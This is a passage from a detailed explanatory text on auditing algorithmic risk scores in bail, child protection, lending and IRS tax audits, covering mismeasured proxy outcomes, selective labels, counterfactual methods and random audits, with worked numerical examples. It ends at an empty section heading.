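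Suppose doctors' diagnoses of a disease are unreliable. A very accurate test shows that some patients don't have the disease, but doctors diagnose 5 percent of them with it anyway, so f is 0.05. Other research shows that 20 percent of all patients have the disease, while 14 percent are diagnosed with it. Since 0.14 = 0.20d + 0.80 × 0.05, d is 0.5, meaning that half of the patients with the disease are diagnosed. A patient with a 23 percent chance of being diagnosed therefore has a (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.5 − 0.05) = 40 percent chance of having the disease.

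Guerdan and colleagues estimate d and f separately for each decision, because a decision can change how the proxy behaves. They re-examined the care programme that used medical cost as a proxy for need. Among patients outside the programme, the cost label wrongly indicated high need for 37 percent of those without high need and missed 39 percent of those with it. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64 and 13 percent. The researchers suggest that closer supervision raised the cost of enrolled patients' care. It may have, but the hospital also chose patients partly by using a score that predicted cost, so some of the difference could have existed before enrolment.

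The method assumes that, for a given decision, d and f are the same for everyone, and that the data include every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The first assumption fits policing poorly. Even when it holds, the error rates are hard to estimate. In one simulation, the proxy missed 40 percent of true cases and never gave a false alarm. A model that ignored the error was right 51 percent of the time. The full correction raised this to 69 percent with estimated error rates and 74 percent with the true ones, compared with 77 percent for a model trained on the target itself. But when the miss and false alarm rates were both 20 percent, a model that ignored the error was right 75 percent of the time, and correcting it with estimated rates lowered this to 67 percent.

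An analyst who doesn't know the exact error rates may still know roughly what they are. A Bayesian model takes a range of possible rates, with a probability for each, and produces a range of corrected predictions. If 10 percent of a group have an arrest and the detection rate is between 25 and 50 percent, the true rate of offending is between 20 and 40 percent. More arrest records would barely narrow that range.

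*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) proposes models of this kind. A hierarchical model treats the groups as related, so its estimates for a group with little data draw on the others. This helps if detection is similar across groups. If one neighbourhood is unlike the rest, the model may pull that neighbourhood's estimate in the wrong direction, and arrest records alone may not reveal the error.

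### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Hidden error also matters to the debate over fairness constraints. Critics say that forcing a score to treat groups alike makes it less accurate, so courts release more people who go on to offend. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) replies that this accuracy is measured against re-arrest records, which exaggerate offending by Black people relative to white people. A constraint that makes a score worse at predicting re-arrest could leave it equally good at predicting offending, or better.

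The logic is sound, but the experiments on COMPAS data do not measure offending. One comparison seems to measure agreement with COMPAS's own ratings. Requiring demographic parity lowered this agreement from 76 to 53 percent for Black people and from 82 to 78 percent for everyone else. Another comparison uses re-arrest within two years. Its tables treat low risk as the "positive" result, so the version below restates the counts in terms of people rated high risk. Each constrained model appears next to the unconstrained model from the same run. Equalised odds requires groups to have equal false positive and false negative rates.

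| People rated high risk | No constraint, first run | Demographic parity | No constraint, second run | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people (of 621) | 218 | 14 | 296 | 156 |
| Other people (of 623) | 82 | 9 | 135 | 63 |
| People with a re-arrest (of 441) | 210 | 20 | 290 | 180 |
| People without a re-arrest (of 803) | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Agreement with re-arrest, everyone | 74 percent | 66 percent | 77 percent | 76 percent |

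The model with demographic parity treats the groups alike mainly because it rates almost nobody as high risk. A tool that rated nobody as high risk would match re-arrest outcomes in 65 percent of cases.

The constrained model classifies 103 fewer people correctly than the unconstrained one. Sensitivity analysis can show what it would take to close that gap. About 50 of the 441 people with a re-arrest would have to be innocent of whatever the score is meant to predict, and they would have to be people whom only the unconstrained model rated as high risk. Hidden offending can't close the gap, because the constrained model rated nearly everyone who would be newly counted as an offender as low risk.

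That is plausible if the target is violent crime, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say it should be, because many re-arrests are for other offenses. But with that target, overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a score is useful. If one person in ten commits a violent crime, a tool that rates nobody as high risk is right 90 percent of the time.

Demographic parity removes the bias in the label only if the groups offend at the same rate. In this sample, 42 percent of Black people and 29 percent of others had a new arrest, so equal offending would mean that police detected Black offenders about 1.5 times as often. That is plausible for some drug crimes but doubtful for violent crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that a constraint could correct too much or too little, and that it helps to know how biased arrest data are. Their conclusion that the constraint has no real drawback depends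 on the size of that bias, which is unknown. Even the right amount of correction for a group would not show which of its members had committed undetected offenses.

The results for equalised odds support their case better. Even by the measure they criticise, agreement with re-arrest, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They also cite research on "model multiplicity", the finding that a prediction problem nearly always has several equally accurate models, some with smaller disparities than others. Neither point depends on assumptions about hidden offending. But the constrained model missed 110 more people who were re-arrested, while wrongly rating 102 fewer people as high risk. A court that considers a missed offender much worse than a needless detention would still consider that a worse result.

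## Counterfactual audits: outcomes under decisions that were not taken

Re-arrest data can leave out people who offended while free but whom police missed. Defendants whom a judge keeps in jail have no chance to be re-arrested, so an audit that includes them has to estimate what they would have done if released.

Researchers use "counterfactual" to describe the outcome a person would have had under a different decision. They also use it to describe the score a person would have received if an input, usually race or sex, had been different. The methods for estimating the two have little in common, and an estimate of one can't be used as an estimate of the other.

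### The missing 300

Suppose that judges in one court release 700 of 1,000 defendants and detain the other 300, and police re-arrest 140 of those released before trial. If the judges had released everyone, the re-arrest rate would have been between 14 percent (140 in 1,000), if police re-arrested none of the 300 detained defendants, and 44 percent (440 in 1,000), if they re-arrested all of them. The records are consistent with any rate in that range.

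The selective labels problem arises when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe what that person would have done if released. The data therefore give only a range for the outcome rate if everyone had been released, from the rate if none of the detained people would have had the outcome to the rate if all of them would have. The width of this range equals the share of people detained, and more cases from the same court won't narrow it. In the New York data behind the supervised release tool, judges released only about half of the defendants, so the range would be more than 48 percentage points wide.

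Analysts often avoid the problem with an unstated assumption. If they study only released defendants, they get a rearrest rate of 20 percent, which is right for the whole group only if detained defendants would have been rearrested at the same rate. If their database records every detained defendant as having no new arrest, they get 14 percent, which is right only if none of those defendants would have been rearrested after release.

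Lenders also can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and doctors can't observe what tests would have shown in patients they did not test. A score can make this problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker whose published score determines whose outcomes it will observe and also changes the population it scores, so each round of data differs from the last in both the population and the people whose outcomes are observed.

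### Adjusting for recorded factors

Auditors can narrow the range by comparing detained defendants with released ones whose court records are similar, including any past arrests those records list.

| Past arrests | Defendants | Released | New arrest | Rate among the released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 500 | 50 | 10 percent |
| One or more | 400 | 200 | 90 | 45 percent |

If detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, 60 of the first group and 180 of the second would have had a new arrest. That makes 240 in 1,000, or 24 percent.

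Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, extend this idea to records with many features. Let T = 0 stand for the baseline decision, which here is release, and T = 1 for the alternative. Y⁰ is the outcome a person would have under the baseline. Their estimate of its average is the mean, over everyone, of

ŝ₀(X) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π̂(X))] × (Y − ŝ₀(X)).

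Here ŝ₀(X) is a model's prediction of the outcome under the baseline decision, and π̂(X) is the estimated chance that someone with features X gets the alternative decision. The second part corrects the prediction using people whose baseline outcomes were observed, giving more weight to those who resemble the people whose outcomes are missing.

Suppose the model wrongly predicts a rate of 40 percent for the 400 defendants with past arrests, or 160 new arrests. Among the 200 whom judges released, it predicts 80 new arrests, 10 fewer than the actual 90. Because judges released half of the group, the correction doubles this shortfall and adds 20 to the estimate, giving the correct total of 180. The estimate is also right if the prediction model is correct and the model of judges' decisions is wrong, so statisticians call the method doubly robust. Coston and colleagues use the same correction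 to estimate calibration and error rates under the baseline decision.

The method's estimates can be wrong if both models are wrong, and it needs two assumptions that often fail in court. The first, exchangeability, means that among people with the same recorded features, the judge's decision is unrelated to what they would have done if released. A judge who detains a man because of something said at the hearing violates this assumption, and an auditor can't detect the violation from the records.

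The second is positivity, which requires everyone to have some chance of the baseline decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because people whom any human would detain never have labels. If nobody with certain features is ever released, no weighting can recover their outcomes.

### People who look safe because someone helped them

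In child protection, every family has an outcome, but the outcomes follow different decisions. Suppose 100 families have serious problems and 100 have mild ones. Without an investigation, 80 of the serious group and 20 of the mild group would be the subject of another call to the child abuse hotline within six months. The agency investigates 90 of the serious cases and none of the mild ones, and the help that follows cuts the risk for the investigated families to 10 percent. There will then be new calls about 9 of those 90 families and 8 of the 10 serious cases that were not investigated. That makes 17 families in the serious group, compared with 20 in the mild group.

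A score trained on these records would rate the families with serious problems as safer. If the agency used the score to decide whom to investigate, it would withdraw the help that had made these families look safe.

Coston and colleagues found signs of this in more than 30,000 hotline calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They trained one model on the recorded outcomes of all calls, and a second only on calls that the agency had not investigated, so that the second would predict the risk of a new referral without an investigation. The first model looked better when measured against the recorded outcomes, but the second looked better under the doubly robust estimate.

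The second model appeared to be poorly calibrated by race when checked against recorded outcomes, because the agency was more likely to investigate cases involving Black families and thereby reduce their risk. But it was well calibrated for both Black and white families according to the doubly robust estimate.

The doubly robust comparison relies on the same assumption as the second model, so it isn't independent evidence that the model is better. A separate check tested how well each model predicted whether officials would later place a child outside the home. The first model's AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the second's was 0.62. If the agency had used each model to select half of the calls for investigation, about its actual rate, the first would have screened out nearly half of the cases that ended in placement, and the second 27 percent. Placement is itself an official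 decision, so this shows that the second model agrees better with caseworkers, not necessarily that it detects abuse better.

Helping some of the people a score flags can also distort a fairness test. In an example from Coston and colleagues, a school tutors only boys because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, and everyone with a tutor passes the exam. Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, 40 of each would fail without a tutor, and a score identifies all 80 correctly. The 40 boys get tutors and pass. Comparing the score with exam results makes it seem biased against boys, because it flagged 40 of the 100 boys who passed and none of the 60 girls who passed. Yet it correctly predicted how every student would have done without a tutor. Coston and colleagues also show with data that adjusting a model to equalise error rates on observed outcomes can widen the gap in error rates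 on counterfactual outcomes.

### Lenient and strict judges

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, even in traits that nobody recorded. Any difference in release rates therefore comes from the judges.

Suppose the 1,000 defendants in the example all went to strict judges, and another 1,000 went to lenient judges, who released 900. Police re-arrested 200 of those 900. From the lenient judges' cases alone, the re-arrest rate if everyone were released would be between 20 percent (if none of the 100 detained defendants would have been re-arrested) and 30 percent (if all of them would have been). Because defendants were randomly assigned to judges, the same range applies to the strict judges' defendants and replaces the original range of 14 to 44 percent.

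*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses differences between decision-makers to compare them with a score. Its method, contraction, has four steps:

1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judge released.
2. Rank them by the score.
3. Remove the highest scorers until the share of that judge's cases still released matches a stricter judge's release rate.
4. Count the new arrests among those who remain, and divide by all of the lenient judge's cases.

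In the example, removing 200 of the 900 leaves 700, the number that the strict judges released. If 110 of these 700 were arrested again, the score's failure rate is 11 percent, compared with the strict judges' 14 percent. The calculation doesn't require guessing what a detained defendant would have done, so it works even if judges act on information missing from the data.

This evaluates a joint decision, though, in which the lenient judges detain 100 people and the score selects 200 more to detain. A court that relied on the score alone might release some of those 100. If it released 30 of them in place of 30 others, there could be as many as 140 new arrests, which would eliminate the score's advantage. Contraction also can't assess a release rate above that of the most lenient judge. The method's developers tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

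*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to bail decisions in New York City. Its main outcome was failure to appear in court, because state law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. In one simulation, ranking defendants by the score reduced missed hearings by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in missed hearings.

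Contraction alone cannot produce those headline figures, because the score would release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated these people's outcomes from those of similar defendants whom judges had released, then repeated the analysis assuming that jailed defendants were riskier than they appeared.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

With many judges, an analyst can plot each judge's release rate against the re-arrest rate among the people that judge released, then extrapolate to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. In the example, the re-arrest rate among released defendants was 20 percent for the strict judges and 22.2 percent for the lenient ones. A straight line through those points reaches 23.3 percent at full release.

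That estimate implies that about 33 of the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judges detained would have had a new arrest. It could easily be too low, because those defendants may be much riskier than the 200 extra people whom the lenient judges released, who accounted for 60 more arrests, a rate of 30 percent. If the rate among the detained defendants were 60 percent, the overall rate would be 26 percent. The method therefore depends on having some judges who release nearly everyone, so that the extrapolation is short.

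*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) used this approach to estimate the average risk of pretrial misconduct for white and Black defendants in New York City. With selective labels, misconduct is observed only among released defendants, so an estimate of risk among all defendants is needed to calculate release rates for those who would and would not have had a new arrest. If 233 of the strict judges' 1,000 defendants would have had a new arrest if released, then the judges released 140 of those 233, or 60 percent, and 560 of the other 767, or 73 percent. Calculating these rates separately for each race shows whether judges release Black and white defendants who would behave the same way at the same rate.

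Arnold and colleagues attribute two thirds of the racial gap in release rates to the disparate impact of judges' decisions, meaning that judges release people of different races at different rates even when they have the same potential for misconduct. Differences in measured risk explain the rest. The same researchers have since applied extrapolation to algorithms.

Even when cases are randomly assigned, a comparison between judges can mix the effect of whom they release with the effect of the conditions they set. A strict judge may release fewer people and also impose tighter supervision on those they do release, which could change those people's behaviour.

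### Bounds when judges know more than the data

When cases aren't randomly assigned, or no judge is lenient enough, an auditor can limit how much detained and released people differ. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, start from the identity

risk if released = μ₁(x) + π₀(x) δ(x).

Among people with features x, μ₁ is the re-arrest rate of those whom judges released, and π₀ is the share detained. The unknown quantity δ is the re-arrest rate detained people would have had if released, minus μ₁. Adjusting for recorded factors assumes that δ is zero. The 14 to 44 percent range comes from assuming nothing about δ. Rambachan and colleagues let the auditor choose limits on δ between these two extremes.

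A simple assumption is that detained people's rate is Γ times that of released people with the same features. In the example, a Γ of 1 implies 100 new arrests among the 300 detained defendants (10 among those with no past arrests and 90 among the others). The overall rate is therefore (140 + 100Γ) / 1,000, which is 24 percent if Γ is 1 and 34 percent if Γ is 2. Because cases are randomly assigned, the lenient judges' cases imply that the overall rate is at most 30 percent, so Γ cannot exceed 1.6.

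An auditor can also use a second outcome that is known for everyone. A lender can't see whether a rejected applicant would have defaulted on a loan, but may know whether they defaulted on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues assume that the two outcomes agree equally often for accepted and rejected applicants. If they agree 90 percent of the time and 5 percent of rejected applicants defaulted on a card, between 5 and 15 percent of them would have defaulted on the loan.

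The researchers tried the first kind of bound on 372,346 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between 2017 and 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2 percent of those loans defaulted within five months. Some applicants had turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because they had a better offer elsewhere, so the missing outcomes reflected customers' decisions as well as the bank's.

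A basic score had an AUC of 0.637 if Γ was 1. If applicants without loans could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as similar borrowers, the AUC could be from 0.575 to 0.705. If the bank lent only to the safest third, allowing for a Γ of up to 2 when building the score would also change the decision for about 10 percent of applicants.

The basic score also appeared less accurate for people with lower incomes. Its mean squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The ranges for the two groups overlap only if Γ can be as high as 1.69, so missing outcomes could explain the gap only if the hidden difference were at least that large. By AUC, however, there was almost no gap even at a Γ of 1 (0.616 and 0.603).

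The squared errors are oddly large. If 2 percent of borrowers default, predicting a 2 percent risk for everyone would give an error of about 0.02, so either the score greatly exaggerates risk or the test data contained many more defaults than the full sample. The example is a good demonstration of how to find the breakdown value of 1.69, but it is weak evidence about lending.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies the best available trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, has the same limits as earlier work. Its method gives single estimates of these trade-offs if recorded factors explain whose outcomes are missing and everyone has some chance of having their outcome observed. If decision-makers see information that is missing from the data, the method can give only ranges, and only for certain ways of measuring error.

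### What else the decision-maker cares about

A score can beat judges at predicting missed hearings because judges also weigh other things. A judge might release a mother who is likely to miss a hearing because her children depend on her, or detain a man who would certainly turn up because he has threatened a witness. If only missed hearings count, both decisions look like mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted-payoff bias, because the comparison leaves out some of what the decision-maker values.

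To test for it, they checked the release decisions their score would produce against other outcomes that judges might care about. Every category of crime would have fallen, including violent crime, although the main results concerned court appearance. They also found that the city could make these gains while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. So judges' concern about violence or racial equality doesn't seem to explain why the score did better.

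This is persuasive for the goals they could measure. But an auditor can test only for omitted payoffs that someone has recorded, and no database records how much a family would suffer if a parent went to jail, or how frightened a victim is. The crime measures also come from arrests again.

The same caution applies to research on judges who override scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions. In Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Both results are about predicting misconduct, but a judge may predict it well and still override a score for another reason, such as concern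 for a defendant's children.

None of this shows what happens when judges get a score. Liu and colleagues argue that introducing a score is a change of policy, so an evaluation should cover the resulting decisions and outcomes as well as the predictions. They note that other reforms are often introduced at the same time, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable.

An experiment avoids that problem and part of the selective labels problem. Suppose a court randomly chooses the cases in which judges see a score. In 1,000 cases without the score, judges release 700 people, and police re-arrest 140 of them. In 1,000 cases with it, judges also release 700, but police re-arrest 120. Let N be the unknown number of people in each group who would be re-arrested if released. Without the score, judges detain N − 140 of them, so the other 300 − (N − 140) = 440 − N detainees would not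 have been re-arrested. With the score, that number is 420 − N. Whatever N is, judges who see the score detain 20 fewer people who would not have been re-arrested.

Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a general method of this kind, which *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes as an improvement on the heuristics in common use. They applied it to their own randomised trial of a pretrial risk score and found that the score's recommendations did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. This result is much less favourable than that of the New York simulation, but the simulation replaced judges with a score, while the trial gave judges a score they were free to ignore. The two studies also used different scores in different places.

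### The outcome is still re-arrest

All these methods estimate what the record would have contained if the decision had been different. If the court did release all 1,000 defendants, the selective labels problem would be gone, but the re-arrest rate would still depend on how often police catch offenders. (Releasing a random sample would have the same strength and the same weakness.)

The notation in this research can obscure what is being measured. Rambachan and colleagues write Y* for the "true outcome", but in their pretrial example it means a missed hearing or a new arrest after release. An auditor who wants to know about offending has to deal with both missing and mismeasured outcomes. The method of Guerdan and colleagues, described earlier, is one attempt to handle both.

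Mismeasurement can also change conclusions about discrimination. If arrests exaggerate the risk posed by Black defendants relative to white ones, real differences in risk explain less of New York's gap in release rates, and unequal treatment explains more than two thirds of it. If police are less likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, as the incident data on assault and robbery suggest for crimes known to police, unequal treatment explains less than two thirds. In child protection, a new referral depends on whether a teacher or neighbour calls again, so a better estimate of how often children would be referred again without an investigation still only estimates how often someone would call.

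### Changing the person instead of the decision

The second kind of counterfactual audit, the attribute-flip test, is easy to run. The auditor changes one input, such as race, keeps the others fixed and checks whether the score changes. If it does, the model uses that input directly. Isley and colleagues ran a more thorough version by rewriting university applications to change the applicant's apparent gender.

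Most criminal risk scores don't use race as an input, so they automatically pass a flip test on race. In the earlier example of two districts with equal offending rates, a score trained on arrests gives 0.10 to residents of the heavily policed district and 0.05 to residents of the other. Suppose 80 percent of Black people and 20 percent of white people live in the heavily policed district. Changing a person's recorded race doesn't change their score. Yet the average score is 0.09 for Black people and 0.06 for white people, even though both groups offend at the same rate.

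The flip test misses this because it changes race but not the things that race affects, such as where people live. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed a more demanding standard in *Counterfactual Fairness*. It requires that, for a person with features x and race a, the score would have the same distribution if the person's race had been a′:

P(Ŷ_a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | X = x, A = a).

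Checking this takes a causal model, which states how race affects each feature. The auditor uses the person's data to infer background factors that race did not influence, changes race in the model, recalculates the features that depend on it, and computes the score from the new features. If race explains the difference in where people live, the average score for Black people in the two districts would fall from 0.09 to 0.06, so the score would fail. When Kusner and colleagues tried their approach on law school data, a model that merely left out race also failed, and the models built to pass were somewhat less accurate at predicting grades.

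The result is reliable only if the causal model is correct, and people disagree about what race causes. Coston and colleagues point out that the method requires either a full causal model or leaving out important predictors, such as a person's history, and they consider both too restrictive for risk scores. They also object to the standard itself. Suppose a girl is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Treating her as if she had always been a boy lowers her predicted risk, so she might not get a tutor she needs.

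Passing the causal test also doesn't mean that a score measures offending. A score that gave everyone the same number would pass. A score that reflected differences in detection unrelated to race could pass too, such as differences between police departments that serve areas with the same racial mix.

An accurate score can also fail the simple flip test. Suppose police catch half of the offences committed by Black people and a quarter of those committed by white people. Two past arrests then suggest about four offences by a Black person and eight by a white person. A score that measured offending correctly would therefore change if the recorded race were changed and the two arrests were left in place. An auditor who insisted on the flip test would reject that score in favour of one that treated the two arrest records as equivalent.

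*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) argues that a well-meaning public agency should let a model use every predictive characteristic, including race, even if the recorded outcome is biased. The agency can then correct for the bias by setting a different threshold for each group. This works if the bias affects everyone in a group equally. But if detection varies within a group, as it does between neighbourhoods and cities, the model will rank that group's members wrongly, and changing the threshold cannot correct the ranking.

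## Ground-truth checks: random investigation and independent records

Setting a different threshold for each group can't fix a ranking that is wrong within a group, and neither can reanalysing the same records. But an agency that is allowed to investigate anyone can collect new outcomes by choosing people at random, whatever their score, and finding out what they did.

Past enforcement affects whose cases officials examine, and usually nobody knows how likely a given person's case was to be examined. In a random sample, the auditor sets that chance. In the earlier example, police arrested twice as many people in one district as in the other, although 20 percent of people in each offended. If an investigator could examine 500 randomly chosen people from each district and recognise every offence, they would find about 100 offenders in each sample, regardless of how heavily police had patrolled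 the district.

### Designing the sample

Cases can have different chances of being selected, as long as those chances are known. Suppose an agency has 10,000 benefit claims and a score meant to identify incorrect ones. The agency investigates 500 randomly chosen claims from the top tenth of scores and 500 randomly chosen claims from the rest.

| Score | Claims | Investigated | Incorrect claims found | Estimated total |
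|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 500 | 5 | 90 |

Each investigated claim in the top tenth represents two claims, and each of the others represents 18. The estimated error rate is therefore 190 in 10,000, or 1.9 percent. Without the weights, it would be 5.5 percent. Only about half of the incorrect claims fall in the top tenth of scores, which the agency could not have learned by investigating high scorers alone.

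That last estimate rests on five claims, so it is very uncertain. With a 95 percent confidence interval, the number of incorrect claims outside the top tenth could be anywhere from about 30 to 210. Rare outcomes need large samples. To estimate a rate p to within a margin e, with 95 percent confidence, a simple random sample needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

cases. If 2 percent of claims are fraudulent and the auditor wants to be within half a percentage point, n is 3.84 × 0.0196 / 0.000025, or about 3,000. Those 3,000 investigations would find around 60 frauds. Comparing groups takes more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2 and 3 percent, the auditor needs about 3,800 people in each group, and a comparison of people with equal scores needs numbers like that within each band of scores. It makes sense to concentrate the sample near the threshold,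 where the score decides who gets investigated.

Investigators should not know a person's score or why the case reached them. If they do, they may search harder through the files of people with high scores, find more, and make the score look accurate. Once the results are final, the auditor matches the scores to the findings and calculates calibration, error rates and AUC, using the new findings as the outcome.

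A rule for people who don't respond is just as important. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, conducts most of its audits by post. According to *Tax Enforcement*, a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the IRS counts an audit as having found an error if the taxpayer never replies or sends too little evidence. IRS officials said their research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond.

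Random selection would not correct this. Suppose 10 percent of people in each of two groups have made an error, and 20 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other ignore the letter, whether or not they made an error. If silence counts as an error, the measured error rates in a random sample will be about 28 and 46 percent. An auditor should report non-responses separately and try to reach some of those people by other means.

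### Random tax audits in the United States

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes the most thorough use of random investigation to study a score. It found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency does not record race or use it to select returns.

The IRS runs two kinds of audit. Operational audits, which are the vast majority, target returns selected by rules, scores or staff. Research audits cover a stratified random sample of taxpayers, and examiners check those returns almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues used about 148 million returns and 780,000 operational audits for tax year 2014 to measure who was audited, and 71,878 research audits from 2010 to 2014 to measure who owed more than they reported.

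The researchers first had to estimate race. They used census and mortgage data to calculate the probability that each taxpayer was Black given their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then used these probabilities in two ways that err in opposite directions, because treating everyone above 50 percent as Black would be a mistake.

| Estimated chance of being Black | Black people | Audited | Other people | Audited |
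|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 800 | 32 | 200 | 4 |
| 20 percent | 200 | 6 | 800 | 8 |

The true audit rates are 3.8 percent for Black people and 1.2 percent for others, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. The researcher sees only that 36 people were audited in the first row and 14 in the second. One method counts each person as partly Black and partly not, according to the probability that they are Black. It gives rates of 3.16 and 1.84 percent, a gap of 1.3 points, which is too small because the method divides the audits within each row without regard to actual race. The other method fits a straight line. The audit rate rises by 2.2 points as the probability rises by 60 points, so it would rise by 3.7 points from a probability of 0 to 100 percent. This gap is too large because the method also attributes to race whatever else differs between the rows, such as income.

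With D for the true gap, Y for being audited, B for being Black and b for the estimated probability, the two methods give

D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B) and D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

The true gap lies between the two results if both covariances are positive, meaning that Black people are audited more than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and people with a higher estimated probability are audited more than others of the same race. This approach, called partial identification, needs weaker assumptions but gives a range instead of a single figure. To check the two conditions, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which state each person's race. Both conditions held for taxpayers overall and for people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. Voter records from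 six other states gave similar results.

Across all taxpayers, the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, when the IRS audited only about 0.5 percent of returns overall. In the researchers' main calculation, about a fifth of the gap arose because the IRS audits EITC claimants more often than most people and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. Around 70 percent came from differences in audit rates between Black and other EITC claimants. The method that gives the smaller gap puts those rates at about 3.0 percent for Black claimants and 1.0 percent for others. Stanford HAI (2023), which publicised the first version of the study, reports rates of 7.7 and 3.5 percent for single men claiming the credit with dependents.

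### Do audits follow underreporting?

A higher audit rate could be justified if Black claimants underreported more tax. Operational audits can't settle this, since they reveal underreporting only among people the IRS chose. Combined with random audits, they can. For people of one race who underreport by an amount k,

audit rate at k = overall audit rate × (share of audited people at k) / (share of all people at k).

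Researchers can use the research audits to estimate what share of a group owes a certain amount, and from that calculate how often the IRS audits those people. If the IRS audits 3 percent of a group, and people who owe that amount make up 20 percent of those audited but only 10 percent of the group, then the IRS audits 6 percent of the people who owe that amount. Elzayn and colleagues found that Black EITC claimants tended to underreport more than others, but that the IRS also audited them more often than other claimants at every level of underreporting, including none.

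Next, the researchers treated the research audits as the whole population and simulated different ways of choosing 1.45 percent of EITC claimants, the actual audit rate. Some simulations ranked returns by what the audits had found, which an agency could do only if it knew the results in advance. Others ranked them by a model's predictions from information the IRS has before an audit.

| Basis for selection | Black claimants audited | Others audited | Average underreporting | Returns with a wrongly claimed dependent |
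|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00 percent | 1.04 percent | – | – |
| Total underreporting, known | 0.74 percent | 1.63 percent | $22,578 | 27 percent |
| Total underreporting, predicted | 0.45 percent | 1.71 percent | $10,164 | 4 percent |
| Wrongly claimed credits, known | 2.31 percent | 1.23 percent | $9,595 | 80 percent |
| Wrongly claimed credits, predicted | 2.84 percent | 1.09 percent | $5,952 | 33 percent |

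Changing the objective reverses the gap. The largest sums come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, because hidden income isn't capped the way a wrongly claimed credit is. Those people are disproportionately not Black. Errors about dependents, however, were more common on Black claimants' returns (27 percent, compared with 16 percent). The researchers suggest that one cause is the law, which often stops people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child. This rule affects Black Americans more because their marriage rates are lower.

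The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, so the simulation can't prove which objective produced the actual gap. But government documents describe the main programme for selecting EITC returns as a search for people who don't qualify for credits, and the model that predicts wrongly claimed credits produces audit rates close to the real ones. That match would be hard to explain if the agency had been targeting total underreporting.

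IRS managers also watch the "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no extra revenue. Keeping it low favours returns that probably contain some error, even a small one. Stanford HAI reported that, in the first version of the study, ranking returns by the chance of at least $100 of underreporting selected more Black taxpayers than ranking them by the amount. The later version found the opposite for credits, where ranking by the chance of an error produced a smaller racial gap than ranking by its size. If the IRS was mainly pursuing credits, a preference for likely errors over large ones doesn't explain the racial gap.

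Prediction errors seem to explain some of the gap between Black claimants and others. An agency that knew exactly which credits were wrongly claimed, and cared only about those, would still produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points, a little over half of the actual 1.96. Missing data may explain part of the rest. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child, so a father who qualifies for the credit is harder to confirm if his details are missing. They were missing for 54 percent of children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 37 percent on others'.

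Whether audits should target total underreporting is a policy question that can't be settled by random audits. One could reasonably think the government should take more care over money it pays out than over tax it fails to collect. Business income also costs more to audit. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, and switching the objective to total underreporting would raise the share of such returns from 3 to 93 percent of those audited. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but with a fixed staff the IRS would have to do fewer audits.

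The simulations also depend on a small part of the sample. If EITC claimants made up 19 percent of the research audits, as they did of all returns, the top 1.45 percent of them would be only about 200 returns. Research audits also miss some underreporting. Earlier work found that they miss it mostly at very high incomes, so this probably matters little for EITC claimants unless examiners miss more in one racial group than in another.

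### What the IRS changed

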